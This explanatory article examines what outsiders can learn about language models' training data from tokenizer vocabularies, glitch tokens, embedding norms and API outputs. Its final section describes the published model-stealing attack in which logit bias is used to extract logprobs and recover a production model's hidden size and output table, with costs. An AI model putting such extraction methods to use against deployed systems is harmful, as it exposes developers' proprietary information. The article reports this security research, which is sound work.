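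Because the member sites were chosen at random, members and non-members should not differ in age or subject. The researchers checked this by training a classifier on only the words on each site, without using the tokenizer. Its AUC was 0.513, barely better than guessing. Many membership tests on language models lack this safeguard.

Because the count B is unknown, the researchers instead used shadow tokenizers, which imitate the target. They trained these on other random selections of sites, some with the site in question and some without it. Training 96 shadow tokenizers took about two and a quarter hours, whereas training 96 large language models would be prohibitively expensive.

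They compared five tests. These are the results for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4o's.

| Test | What it measures | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary Overlap | Whether the target contains tokens that only shadow tokenizers trained with the site have | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| Frequency Estimation | Whether the target contains a rare token that occurs mostly on the site | 0.740 | 27.9% |
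| Naive Bayes | How likely it is that at least one rare token came from the site | 0.572 | 10.7% |
| Compression Rate | How few tokens the site's text needs | 0.509 | 0.8% |
| Merge Similarity | Whether the target's merge order resembles that of shadow tokenizers trained with the site | 0.495 | 0.9% |

Vocabulary Overlap works as follows:

1. Train shadow tokenizers with the site and without it.
2. Discard every token that turns up in both groups, which leaves only the distinctive ones.
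3. Compare the target's remaining tokens with those of each shadow tokenizer, by dividing the number they share by the number in either.
4. Subtract the average for the tokenizers trained without the site from the average for those trained with it. A high result points to membership.

Frequency Estimation is faster because it needs only one shadow tokenizer. For each rare token, it calculates the share of the token's occurrences that come from the site and multiplies that share by a measure of the token's rarity. The site's score is the highest of these products. The researchers estimated rarity with a power law, in which the frequency of the token at position i in the merge order is proportional to 1/i^α. For 200,000 tokens, they found an α of 2.764.

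The benchmark has about 2,066 member sites and as many non-members, so Vocabulary Overlap's result corresponds to about 715 members found and 21 non-members wrongly flagged. Tong and colleagues also report that both leading tests find nearly 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A single false alarm among 2,066 non-members would already be a rate of about 0.05%, so the reported rate allows no false alarms and means that nearly a tenth of the members scored higher than every non-member.

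Larger vocabularies reveal more because they include more rare strings. Vocabulary Overlap's AUC rose from 0.693 with 80,000 tokens to 0.771 with 200,000. Larger sites were also easier to detect. With the largest vocabulary, the test detected 29% of member sites with fewer than 400 pages and 62.5% of those with 800 to 1,200 pages, at a 1% false positive rate.

The attacks found fewer members when the samples were a poor match for the target's training data. The researchers trained a target tokenizer on the Pile, a different public collection, while still drawing the shadow tokenizers' text from C4. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.757, but the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate fell from 34.6% to 21%. For Frequency Estimation, it fell from 27.9% to 13%. An outsider studying a closed model would always face such a mismatch, and probably a worse one.

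### Would it work on a commercial tokenizer?

No outsider knows which websites were used to train a commercial tokenizer, so nobody has been able to check whether its vocabulary reveals them. Tong and colleagues instead compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial vocabularies. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, had an overlap of only 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1. Commercial vocabularies thus contain many distinctive tokens, but a different mix of languages could produce them as easily as a different set of websites.

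The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues deleted every token that occurred fewer than 256 times in the tokenizer's training data, which removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary. With so many rare tokens included, a small site could push a string into the vocabulary by using it a few dozen times. If a developer trains a tokenizer of the same size on a hundred times as much text, the number of occurrences a string needs for inclusion rises about a hundredfold, and so does the number a site must supply.

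The same caution applies to planted text. Tong and colleagues invented a five-letter string, inserted it 40 times into a single document and then detected such documents without error. A publisher might hope to mark its pages this way, but 40 uses would probably fall far short of the threshold for inclusion in a commercial tokenizer's vocabulary. Detection is more likely to work for a site as large as Reddit, whose users repeat the same names and phrases across millions of pages.

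### A stronger test

Jain and colleagues use the same benchmark but look at the site's text as well as the vocabulary. They tokenize the text with the target tokenizer and score the site by how much of its text falls on tokens that few shadow tokenizers have. A long or varied site will use more rare tokens whether or not the target tokenizer was trained on it, so they subtract the site's average score on shadow tokenizers trained without it. This method takes between 8 and 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96.

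| Vocabulary size | AUC, new test | AUC, Vocabulary Overlap | Members found at 1% false positives, new test | Same, Vocabulary Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

The new test ranks the sites much better overall, but at a strict threshold it finds fewer members than the old one for the three smaller vocabularies and only slightly more for the two larger ones. Jain and colleagues explain that results at the strict threshold depend on nearly unique tokens, and small vocabularies have few of them. They also took the old test's figures from Tong and colleagues instead of rerunning it, so a gap of two percentage points deserves little weight. The new test is only a small advance for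 someone who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular site.

The experiments support the idea that merge order contains little evidence of membership. That order depends mostly on frequencies across all the data, and a single site is rarely big enough to change it. Jain and colleagues also searched the vocabulary for other kinds of evidence. The only new measure they found had an AUC of 0.574 and raised the combined test's AUC by just 0.008.

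Outsiders have partly rebuilt Claude's vocabulary from token counts, but they haven't recovered any merge order. They could use the same counts to check which of a website's distinctive strings are tokens. Judging the result would be harder, because the shadow tokenizers have to be trained the same way as Claude's, and outsiders don't know how Anthropic trains its tokenizers.

### Why pruning and shuffling do not hide the evidence

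A developer could try to protect itself by pruning, or deleting rare tokens, before it publishes the tokenizer. When Tong and colleagues deleted tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, Vocabulary Overlap's AUC for the largest vocabulary fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and the share of members it found at a 1% false positive rate fell from 34.6% to 26.5%. Pruning made the tokenizer only slightly less efficient, with the average token covering 5.000 bytes of Wikipedia text instead of 5.025.

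An outsider who knows about the pruning can give more weight to the fairly rare tokens that survived it. With this change, Jain and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.768 on the same pruned vocabulary, but it found only about 13% to 16% of members at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the older test. Pruning therefore leaves a good deal of evidence but makes it much harder to support a confident claim about one site.

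Some of the figures for pruned tokenizers look too high, since deleting tokens should not make the sites easier to identify. At 80,000 tokens, the new test's AUC is 0.822 with this pruning and 0.750 without any. The likely reason is that the researchers refitted the test's weights for the pruned tokenizers but kept them fixed for the others, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

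Deleting the tokens most distinctive of member sites works well against an outsider who doesn't adapt, cutting the AUC from 0.822 to 0.548. But text that relied on a deleted token now breaks into smaller pieces, and Jain and colleagues brought the AUC back up to 0.694 by measuring this fragmentation. Much heavier pruning, which removed 115,000 tokens, still left it at 0.591.

Shuffling the merges does even less. In this defence, the software chooses each merge partly at random instead of always taking the most frequent pair. The AUC stayed between 0.710 and 0.712 however much randomness the researchers added, as expected, because the test ignores merge order. Tong and colleagues found that randomness could weaken their own tests, but only by making the tokenizer much less efficient.

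Another option is to limit how much any one site can add to the counts. This nearly defeated the test for a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (AUC 0.523), but at 200,000 tokens the AUC was 0.725. Jain and colleagues did not test adding random noise to the counts during tokenizer training, so a better defence may exist.

### The Chinese tokens in GPT-4o

The spam phrases that Tianle Cai found in GPT-4o's vocabulary in May 2024 are evidence about a kind of content, not about one website. They show that the tokenizer's data repeated these phrases many times, but not how much of the data was spam. Early reports confused the two. A Language Log post states that such phrases "account for 90% of the language used to train the model", which misreads the finding about the 100 longest Chinese tokens. A reader, Dominik Lukes, objected that the claim was true of neither the tokenizer's data nor the model's.

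The longest tokens are also a biased sample of the training data. Another reader pointed out that spammers repeat themselves often, and in longer phrases than other writers. The few long tokens that weren't spam included "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", which suggest that the data also contained official writing, where long set phrases are common. Ordinary conversation rarely repeats a phrase of ten characters, so it would produce few long tokens even if it made up most of the data.

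*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, examines more than the 100 longest tokens. Six experts with doctorates in fields including Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science labelled every token of more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted: 459 related to gambling, 219 to pornography, 47 to online video, 14 to unofficial games and 34 that were odd. Some of the polluted tokens, such as "watch online" and "free video", are harmless on their own.

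The published abstract of *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* gives a different percentage for the same finding, "more than 23%", which conflicts with the paper's own results. That figure seems to be based on a count of more than 3,500 long Chinese tokens. A corrected version of the paper gives a count of just over 1,600 and a share of more than 40%, though that share covers only pornography and gambling.

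None of these figures is a share of the training data, because each token counts once, however often it occurs. The researchers found no polluted tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and suggest that its training data may have been clean. The absence could also be due to a lack of Chinese text. By the merge-order estimate, all languages other than English made up only about 3% of that tokenizer's data, so few long Chinese phrases of any kind could have been frequent enough to become tokens.

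GPT-4o's gambling tokens don't show that OpenAI collected pages from gambling sites. In mC4, a public multilingual collection of web pages, the researchers found a page from a Chinese news site whose text was mostly normal but had spam at the beginning and end. One of the gambling tokens appeared on that page 67 times. A developer that trusted the news site could have picked up the phrase there without crawling any gambling sites.

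### From a token's number to a share of the data

The same researchers tried to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese data came from pages related to one Japanese adult-film performer, whose name in Chinese characters is a single token. They chose this name because three shorter pieces of it are also tokens and seem to have no other use. The estimate has four steps:

1. Train tokenizers on public collections, count how often each token occurs, and fit a line that relates a token's number to its frequency. Both are on logarithmic scales.
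2. Use the line to convert the name's number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946, into a frequency. The result is 0.000085% of the Chinese text, or less than one byte in a million.
3. Find pages in Common Crawl that contain the name and work out what share of their text it makes up. Dividing 0.000085% by that share gives about 0.5%, the estimated share of pages related to the performer.
4. Mix such pages into the Pile at a rate of 0.5%, train a new tokenizer and see where the name lands. It came out at number 181,497, close to the real 185,946. Higher and lower rates gave clearly different numbers.

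The match in step 4 is weaker support than it seems, because a token's number depends on how often the name occurs, not on how many pages contain it. If half as many pages each used the name twice as often, the token would have the same number. The rebuilt tokenizer therefore can't confirm step 3, which estimates the number of pages from the number of occurrences.

Step 3 is also the hardest to check, because the researchers don't report the share they divided by. Their estimate implies that it was about 0.017%. If that is a share of bytes, the pages used the five-character name only about once every 29,000 characters. That is very rare for spam pages, given that the news page contained one gambling phrase 67 times. If the name were ten times as common on these pages, the estimate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%.

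The paper is unclear about what the 0.5% is a share of. In the abstract, it is a share of GPT-4o's training data, but in the introduction and the formula, it is a share of only the Chinese part. The second reading is more plausible because it doesn't conflict with the estimate by Hayase and colleagues for all Chinese text. Pages related to the performer would then be about 0.004% of the tokenizer's data. But in step 4, the researchers seem to have used 0.5% as a share of the whole mixture, which was mostly English. If so, the quantity they tested with the rebuilt tokenizer is not the one in the formula.

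The researchers had more success with mC4, where they could check their estimate against an actual count. They estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted, and the correct figure was 2.14%. The estimate was too high by nearly half, but still good enough to distinguish 2% from 20%. It combined many tokens, so some of the errors could cancel out, which can't happen in an estimate based on one performer's name. The breakdown into gambling, pornography and other categories was less accurate.

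### Was the name 2.6 times as common as "hello"?

The researchers also report that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often in GPT-4o's training data as a polite Chinese word for "hello". The token numbers make this hard to believe. The name is token 185,946 and the greeting is token 188,633, a difference of only 1.4%. Under the power law that Tong and colleagues fitted to tokenizers of this size, the name would appear only about 1.04 times as often as the greeting ((188,633 / 185,946)^2.764). A ratio of 2.6 would require an exponent of about 67.

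The length of the two tokens probably accounts for the rest. The formula the researchers cite multiplies each token's frequency by its size in bytes. The name has five characters, or 15 bytes, and the greeting has two, or 6 bytes. The difference in length alone gives a ratio of 2.5, and 2.5 × 1.04 is 2.6. On this reading, the name took up 2.6 times as much space in the data as the greeting, but the two occurred about equally often. It would still be surprising for an adult-film performer's name to be as common as a polite greeting. But even this estimate is rough, because tokens with neighbouring numbers can differ greatly in frequency.

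## What do glitch tokens and odd embeddings add?

A vocabulary is evidence of which strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but the model may never have trained on them. Glitch tokens, which a model handles badly, help identify such strings because they were usually rare or absent in its training data. Outsiders can look for glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat or explain a token. They can also examine the token's embedding, but this requires public weights, so for a closed model they have to use a related open-weight model.

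### How a token can go untrained

The simplest cause of glitch tokens is that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data, because the developer filtered out spam after training the tokenizer or reused an old tokenizer.

A token can also go untrained even when the two sets of data are identical, because BPE keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary. In the eleven-word example, "he" had a count of 4 when it became a token, but the next merge turned three of those into "the" and left only one. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains "TheNitrome" as token 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan", a Reddit username, as token 42,090. Wherever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in the tokenized text.

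The effect of training on such a token's embedding depends on the table. In the input table, only text that contains a token trains that token's embedding. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. If weights shrink by 0.003% per step, the embedding of a token that never occurs falls to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting values. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports a milder form of this for rare words, whose embeddings stay closer to their starting values than those of common words, even at the end of training.

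In the output table, every embedding changes at every step, because training lowers the probability of all the tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next all get nearly the same updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Some models use a single table for both input and output, called tied embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that the output side mostly determines the values in such a table.

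### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in early 2023, while sorting GPT token embeddings into clusters and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing. Many of these tokens had embeddings unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings.

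When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then put every token in the vocabulary through a GPT-3 model and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had failed to repeat. ChatGPT failed on 374 of these. Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 133 as truly strange and 241 as merely confusing, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

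They and their readers traced many of the strings. "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "davidjl" come from the names of Reddit users who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards one number at a time. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Other tokens came from the page code of an online shop, crash logs of the game Rocket League, files for the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Nobody could explain one token made of question marks and hyphens.

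Even a unique username doesn't identify the source of the training text. The counters' names also appear in a leaderboard on Reddit and in a GitHub repository for the program that updated the leaderboard. OpenAI could have collected the names from the comments, the leaderboard or the code.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the tokenizer from text that it later left out of the models' training data. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) provides some support for this, reporting that many of the 141 tokens on their later list never occur in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. But filtering can't be the whole explanation. The token "practition" was also on the list, and it occurs just 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings. It would be rare even without filtering, because "practitioner"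 and "practitioners" have their own tokens, which cover nearly every use.

### A systematic search

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search for what they call under-trained tokens:

1. Score every token. If a model has separate tables, the score is the norm (the length) of the token's input embedding, and a low norm suggests little training. If the embeddings are tied, average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and calculate each embedding e's cosine distance from it, 1 − (e·u)/(|e||u|). The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction.
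2. Take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores, leaving out those that ordinary text can't produce or that contain only part of a character.
3. Give the model three repetitive prompts that would lead it to output almost any normal token. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it doing so many times. A candidate is confirmed if its probability stays below 1% throughout.

Land and Bartolo checked the scores against OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied the number of times each token occurred in training. The scores tracked these counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, it confirmed 191. Testing only the lowest-scoring 2% had already found 175.

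Confirmed tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, but some models fall outside that range.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
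| Gemma 7B | Gemma's own | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma's own | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-3.5's, extended | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that mismatched data causes the problem. OLMo has nearly 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX, with almost the same vocabulary but different training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so a glitch is evidence about one model's training and can't be predicted from the tokenizer alone. The counts call for some caution because they also depend on the model. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, which uses the same tokenizer.

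Some tokens reflect how developers processed their data. In Cohere's Command R models, Land and Bartolo found tokens that combine the English flag with invisible characters. They traced these to a step in an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia. For the coding model StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data is public, they traced several long tokens to a single document that repeated one very long Java variable name. A single file can therefore produce a token, at least when the tokenizer's training set is small enough.

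Land and Bartolo also tested their findings on closed models by asking each one to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code and copy every one exactly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that were under-trained in open models using the same tokenizer, including models from other companies. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fits evidence from a leak that Mistral built it from Llama 2. In this case, the glitches revealed more about which model Mistral started from than about the training data.

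### What a failure implies about the data

If a model can't handle a token, the string was most likely common in the text used to build the tokenizer and rare or absent in the model's training data. Before concluding that the developer filtered the string out, an outsider has to rule out that the token is just a fragment left over from building a longer one, that the tokenizer was made for another model family, and that the model is weak. The best candidate for filtered text is a long phrase that isn't part of any longer token, in a tokenizer built for that model family.

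The Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary partly fit that description. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* reports that GPT-4o could repeat 96% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. It correctly explained 88% of the normal tokens and 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older tokenizer splits these phrases into smaller pieces, repeated every phrase of both kinds. It explained 86% of the normal phrases but only 72% of the polluted ones, so part of the gap in GPT-4o's explanations comes from the phrases being obscure.

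These failures could occur even if OpenAI left the phrases in the pretraining data. When the researchers gave GPT models a polluted token, the models tended to answer with related polluted tokens. This would be odd if those tokens had been absent from the training data, because training pushes the probability of unseen tokens towards zero. The researchers think the phrases appeared in pretraining, clustered on spam-filled pages, but not in later training. A model could learn from such pages that one gambling phrase follows another without learning what either means.

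The share of tokens that fail also depends heavily on the test. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% failed the repetition task alone, whereas Land and Bartolo's stricter method confirmed only 0.43% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most tokens that fail a spelling or counting test are probably not missing from the training data. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, for instance, one failure was "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure".

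### Using gpt-oss to examine GPT-5

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-5. In September 2025, Lennart Finke used the gpt-oss embeddings to choose tokens to test on GPT-5. One was the Abkhaz word for "population". When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat it, the model replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

Finke first calculated the norm of every embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms around 2. They were tokens OpenAI had reserved for special uses, bytes that never or rarely occur in text, and one anomalous byte sequence. None was an ordinary word or a spam phrase.

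The English tokens with the highest norms included "accordingly" (247), "code" (244) and "The" (233), which are common in general or in reasoning about code. Among tokens with non-English characters, Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had the highest norms, many around 200, although Finke had expected rare tokens to have low norms.

Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five models to translate each into English and name its language. To limit cost, Finke gave each model only four attempts per token. Finke counted "Japanese" as a correct answer for the language, since a few of the tokens could be either Chinese or Japanese. The published results have 49 rows, with these totals:

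| Model | Right 4 times | Right 2 or 3 times | Right once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models got two tokens right every time: the name of a Chinese nationalist website and a phrase Finke translated as "classic third level". All five failed on eleven others. GPT-5 usually recognized a phrase that roughly means "watch explicit videos for free", though its answers understated the sexual meaning.

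Each phrase is a single token, so the model receives one embedding rather than a series of familiar characters and can't work out the meaning from the parts. To translate the phrase correctly, it must have learned something about that token. Finke also gave the phrases to Claude 4, which always answered correctly. Claude has a different tokenizer and probably read most of them in pieces, so its success shows that the questions were fair but doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the same spam.

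Finke concluded that GPT-5 and gpt-oss were trained on phrases from adult websites, and that the unrecognized phrases were probably not in the training data. The evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the second.

### What the norms can and can't show

Finke's interpretation of the norms assumed that OpenAI used standard weight decay, which OpenAI had not confirmed. One reader objected that the interpretation would fail if gpt-oss had tied embeddings. That objection doesn't hold, because the weight count in OpenAI's model card is large enough for separate input and output embedding tables.

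The comparison between the two groups depends less on the weight-decay assumption. If all the embeddings started with similar norms, those of unseen tokens should have stayed similar to one another, with or without decay. The spam phrases have norms about 100 times those of the reserved tokens and unused bytes. Unless OpenAI initialised them differently, training must have changed the phrases' embeddings, which for an input embedding means that the token occurred in the text. This includes the phrases that no model could translate, so a model's failure to translate a phrase is poor evidence that it was missing from gpt-oss's data.

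A token's embedding norm doesn't reliably show how often the token occurred in training, because norms don't rise steadily with frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* plots norm against frequency for the open model OLMo-1B early in training. Norms in the output table rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, while most norms in the input table had hardly changed. According to earlier work cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), frequent tokens have smaller norms than rare ones, the opposite of the pattern used to find under-trained tokens. In GPT-2's output table, many of the tokens with large norms are rare, including glitch tokens.

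The problem persists in models from 2026. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses embedding norms to estimate how often the individual bytes that make up non-English characters appeared in models' training data. For Qwen3.8 27B, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 4. For two smaller models, Qwen3.5 9B and MiniCPM5, it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60, because norms fell again as frequency rose. Within this group of bytes, the output table was a better guide to frequency in three of the four models, while the input table was better in MiniMax. Without knowing the true frequencies, an outsider can't easily tell which table to trust.

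A norm of 200 in gpt-oss could therefore belong to a very common token or a fairly rare one. The mix of common English words and obscure Abkhaz ones at the top of Finke's lists suggests that both occur. Finke suggested that the high norms of words such as "code" might also come from reinforcement learning on coding problems late in training. Nobody can use these norms to estimate how much Chinese spam OpenAI trained on.

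### What recognition can and can't show

Finke used gpt-oss only to choose the tokens, so GPT-5's translations are direct evidence about GPT-5, whatever the norms mean. But Finke tested no comparison group of Chinese tokens with middling or low norms, so the results can't show whether a high norm predicts recognition or what share of all the spam tokens GPT-5 would recognize.

Four attempts is also a small sample. A model that can translate a phrase half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four. The smaller gpt-oss model did better than the larger one, and GPT-5 nano did better than GPT-5 mini. Chance, differences in training, or how readily each model guesses may partly explain this. Success on several separate attempts is harder to explain by luck, especially for an unusual phrase.

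More attempts wouldn't show when or where a model learned a phrase. It could have come from pretraining or later training, and from several kinds of page:

- an adult or gambling website
- an ordinary page that spammers had filled with their phrases, like the Chinese news page in mC4
- a list of banned phrases for content moderation
- an article or list about the strange tokens themselves, which people had been discussing since May 2024

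GPT-5 could have learned some of these phrases from people making fun of GPT-4o's vocabulary. This is possible even for gpt-oss, whose knowledge cutoff is June 2024.

Finke tried to narrow down the source by searching GitHub for each phrase. Phrases with more search hits tended to get more correct answers from the models, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly). GitHub hosts both spam repositories and moderation blocklists, so it is a plausible source. But, as Finke acknowledged, phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. The evidence for GitHub would be stronger if the correlation remained after controlling for how common each phrase is on the wider web.

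The study is evidence that some of these strings appeared somewhere in the training of GPT-5 and gpt-oss, but not that OpenAI crawled adult websites.

The closest thing to a replication is the earlier test of GPT-4o and related models, which chose its tokens and scored answers differently. GPT-4o explained 44% of the polluted tokens, and GPT-5 translated 57% of Finke's tokens correctly at least twice. In both tests, OpenAI's models could interpret some of these phrases but not others, but the tests differ too much to show whether GPT-5 can interpret more of them than GPT-4o.

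### Models of 2026

Glitch tokens remain common in open models. Tang and colleagues found them in Qwen3.8, Google's Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. If Gemma 4 still shares part of its vocabulary with the closed Gemini models, outsiders could use Gemma 4's embeddings to choose tokens to test on Gemini, as Finke used gpt-oss's embeddings to choose tokens to test on GPT-5.

Reports about closed models need more care, because a strange answer can have nothing to do with a rare token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that when Claude Opus 5 is given the words "see the below" followed by a dash, it produces text that looks like another user's request. According to the post, Claude probably treats the message as an unfinished document and continues it. All the words are ordinary, so the behaviour isn't evidence about the vocabulary or about what Anthropic filtered.

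Developers can also repair glitch tokens without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues' method replaces each known glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string, just before the text reaches the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens in the ten models they studied, which suggests that many of these models could handle the strings and had trouble only when each was a single token.

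Such a repair could also mislead outsiders about what a model was trained on. If OpenAI used it on GPT-5's successors, a model could translate a spam phrase from its separate characters and pass Finke's test for recognition without ever having trained on the phrase. The public tokenizer would still show the phrase as one token. The number of tokens billed for the request might reveal the substitution, but only if OpenAI counted them after making it.

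## What can the probabilities in an API reveal?

Programmers use closed models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Several APIs have returned token probabilities (logprobs) along with the text. Outsiders have used these to work out parts of a model's structure and to score texts, such as pages of a novel, for signs that the model trained on them. Only the scoring bears directly on training data, but the work on structure led OpenAI and Google to restrict their APIs, and such restrictions also make it harder to score texts.

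### Why outputs reveal a model's hidden size

Before a model picks the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden size. Each token also has its own list of the same length, its output embedding. To compute a token's raw score, or logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

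Here is an invented model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2:

| Token | Output embedding | Logit for hidden state (a, b) | Prompt 1: (2, 1) | Prompt 2: (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | a | 2 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | b | 1 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | a + b | 3 | 4 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 2a − b | 3 | −1 |

For every prompt, the logit for "fish" is the sum of those for "cat" and "dog", and the logit for "bird" is twice that for "cat" minus that for "dog". A third prompt therefore always produces a combination of the first two columns. For example, the hidden state (3, 4) gives logits of 3, 4, 7 and 2, the sum of the two columns. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the 201,088 logits can vary in only 2,880 independent directions.

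An outsider who sees only outputs can use this to find the hidden size, by collecting outputs until every new one is a combination of earlier ones and then counting the independent ones. Computers round numbers, so the match is never exact. Software therefore measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction and finds where the variation drops almost to zero.

APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but this is only a small obstacle because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same number from every logit for a prompt. For example, the logits 2, 1, 3 and 3 become the logprobs −1.92, −2.92, −0.92 and −0.92. Subtracting the average from either list gives the same values, −0.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 0.75. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives the general proof.

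### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to OpenAI's models at about the same time. Both teams needed the probabilities of thousands of tokens per prompt, but OpenAI's API showed only the five most likely. They got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word.

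Suppose an outsider adds 20 to the logit of a rare token. This pushes the token into the top five, where its logprob is 8 above that of the usual top token. Without the bias it would have been 12 below, so the rare token is about six millionths as likely as the top token. Each request can measure four tokens this way, since the usual top token takes the fifth place. Measuring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt, but someone who wants only the model's hidden size can stop once the number of tokens measured slightly exceeds that size.

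Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models and were off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 directions. They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every size was correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the output table |
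|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the estimate could be made for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the variation drop between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because faulty outputs could only raise the count and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason isn't strong, as babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536 isn't a power of two. They also inferred that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, which is typical for a hidden size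 of 4,096.

A model's hidden size doesn't reveal what text it was trained on. Developers choose the hidden size for engineering reasons, and two models trained on completely different text can have the same one.

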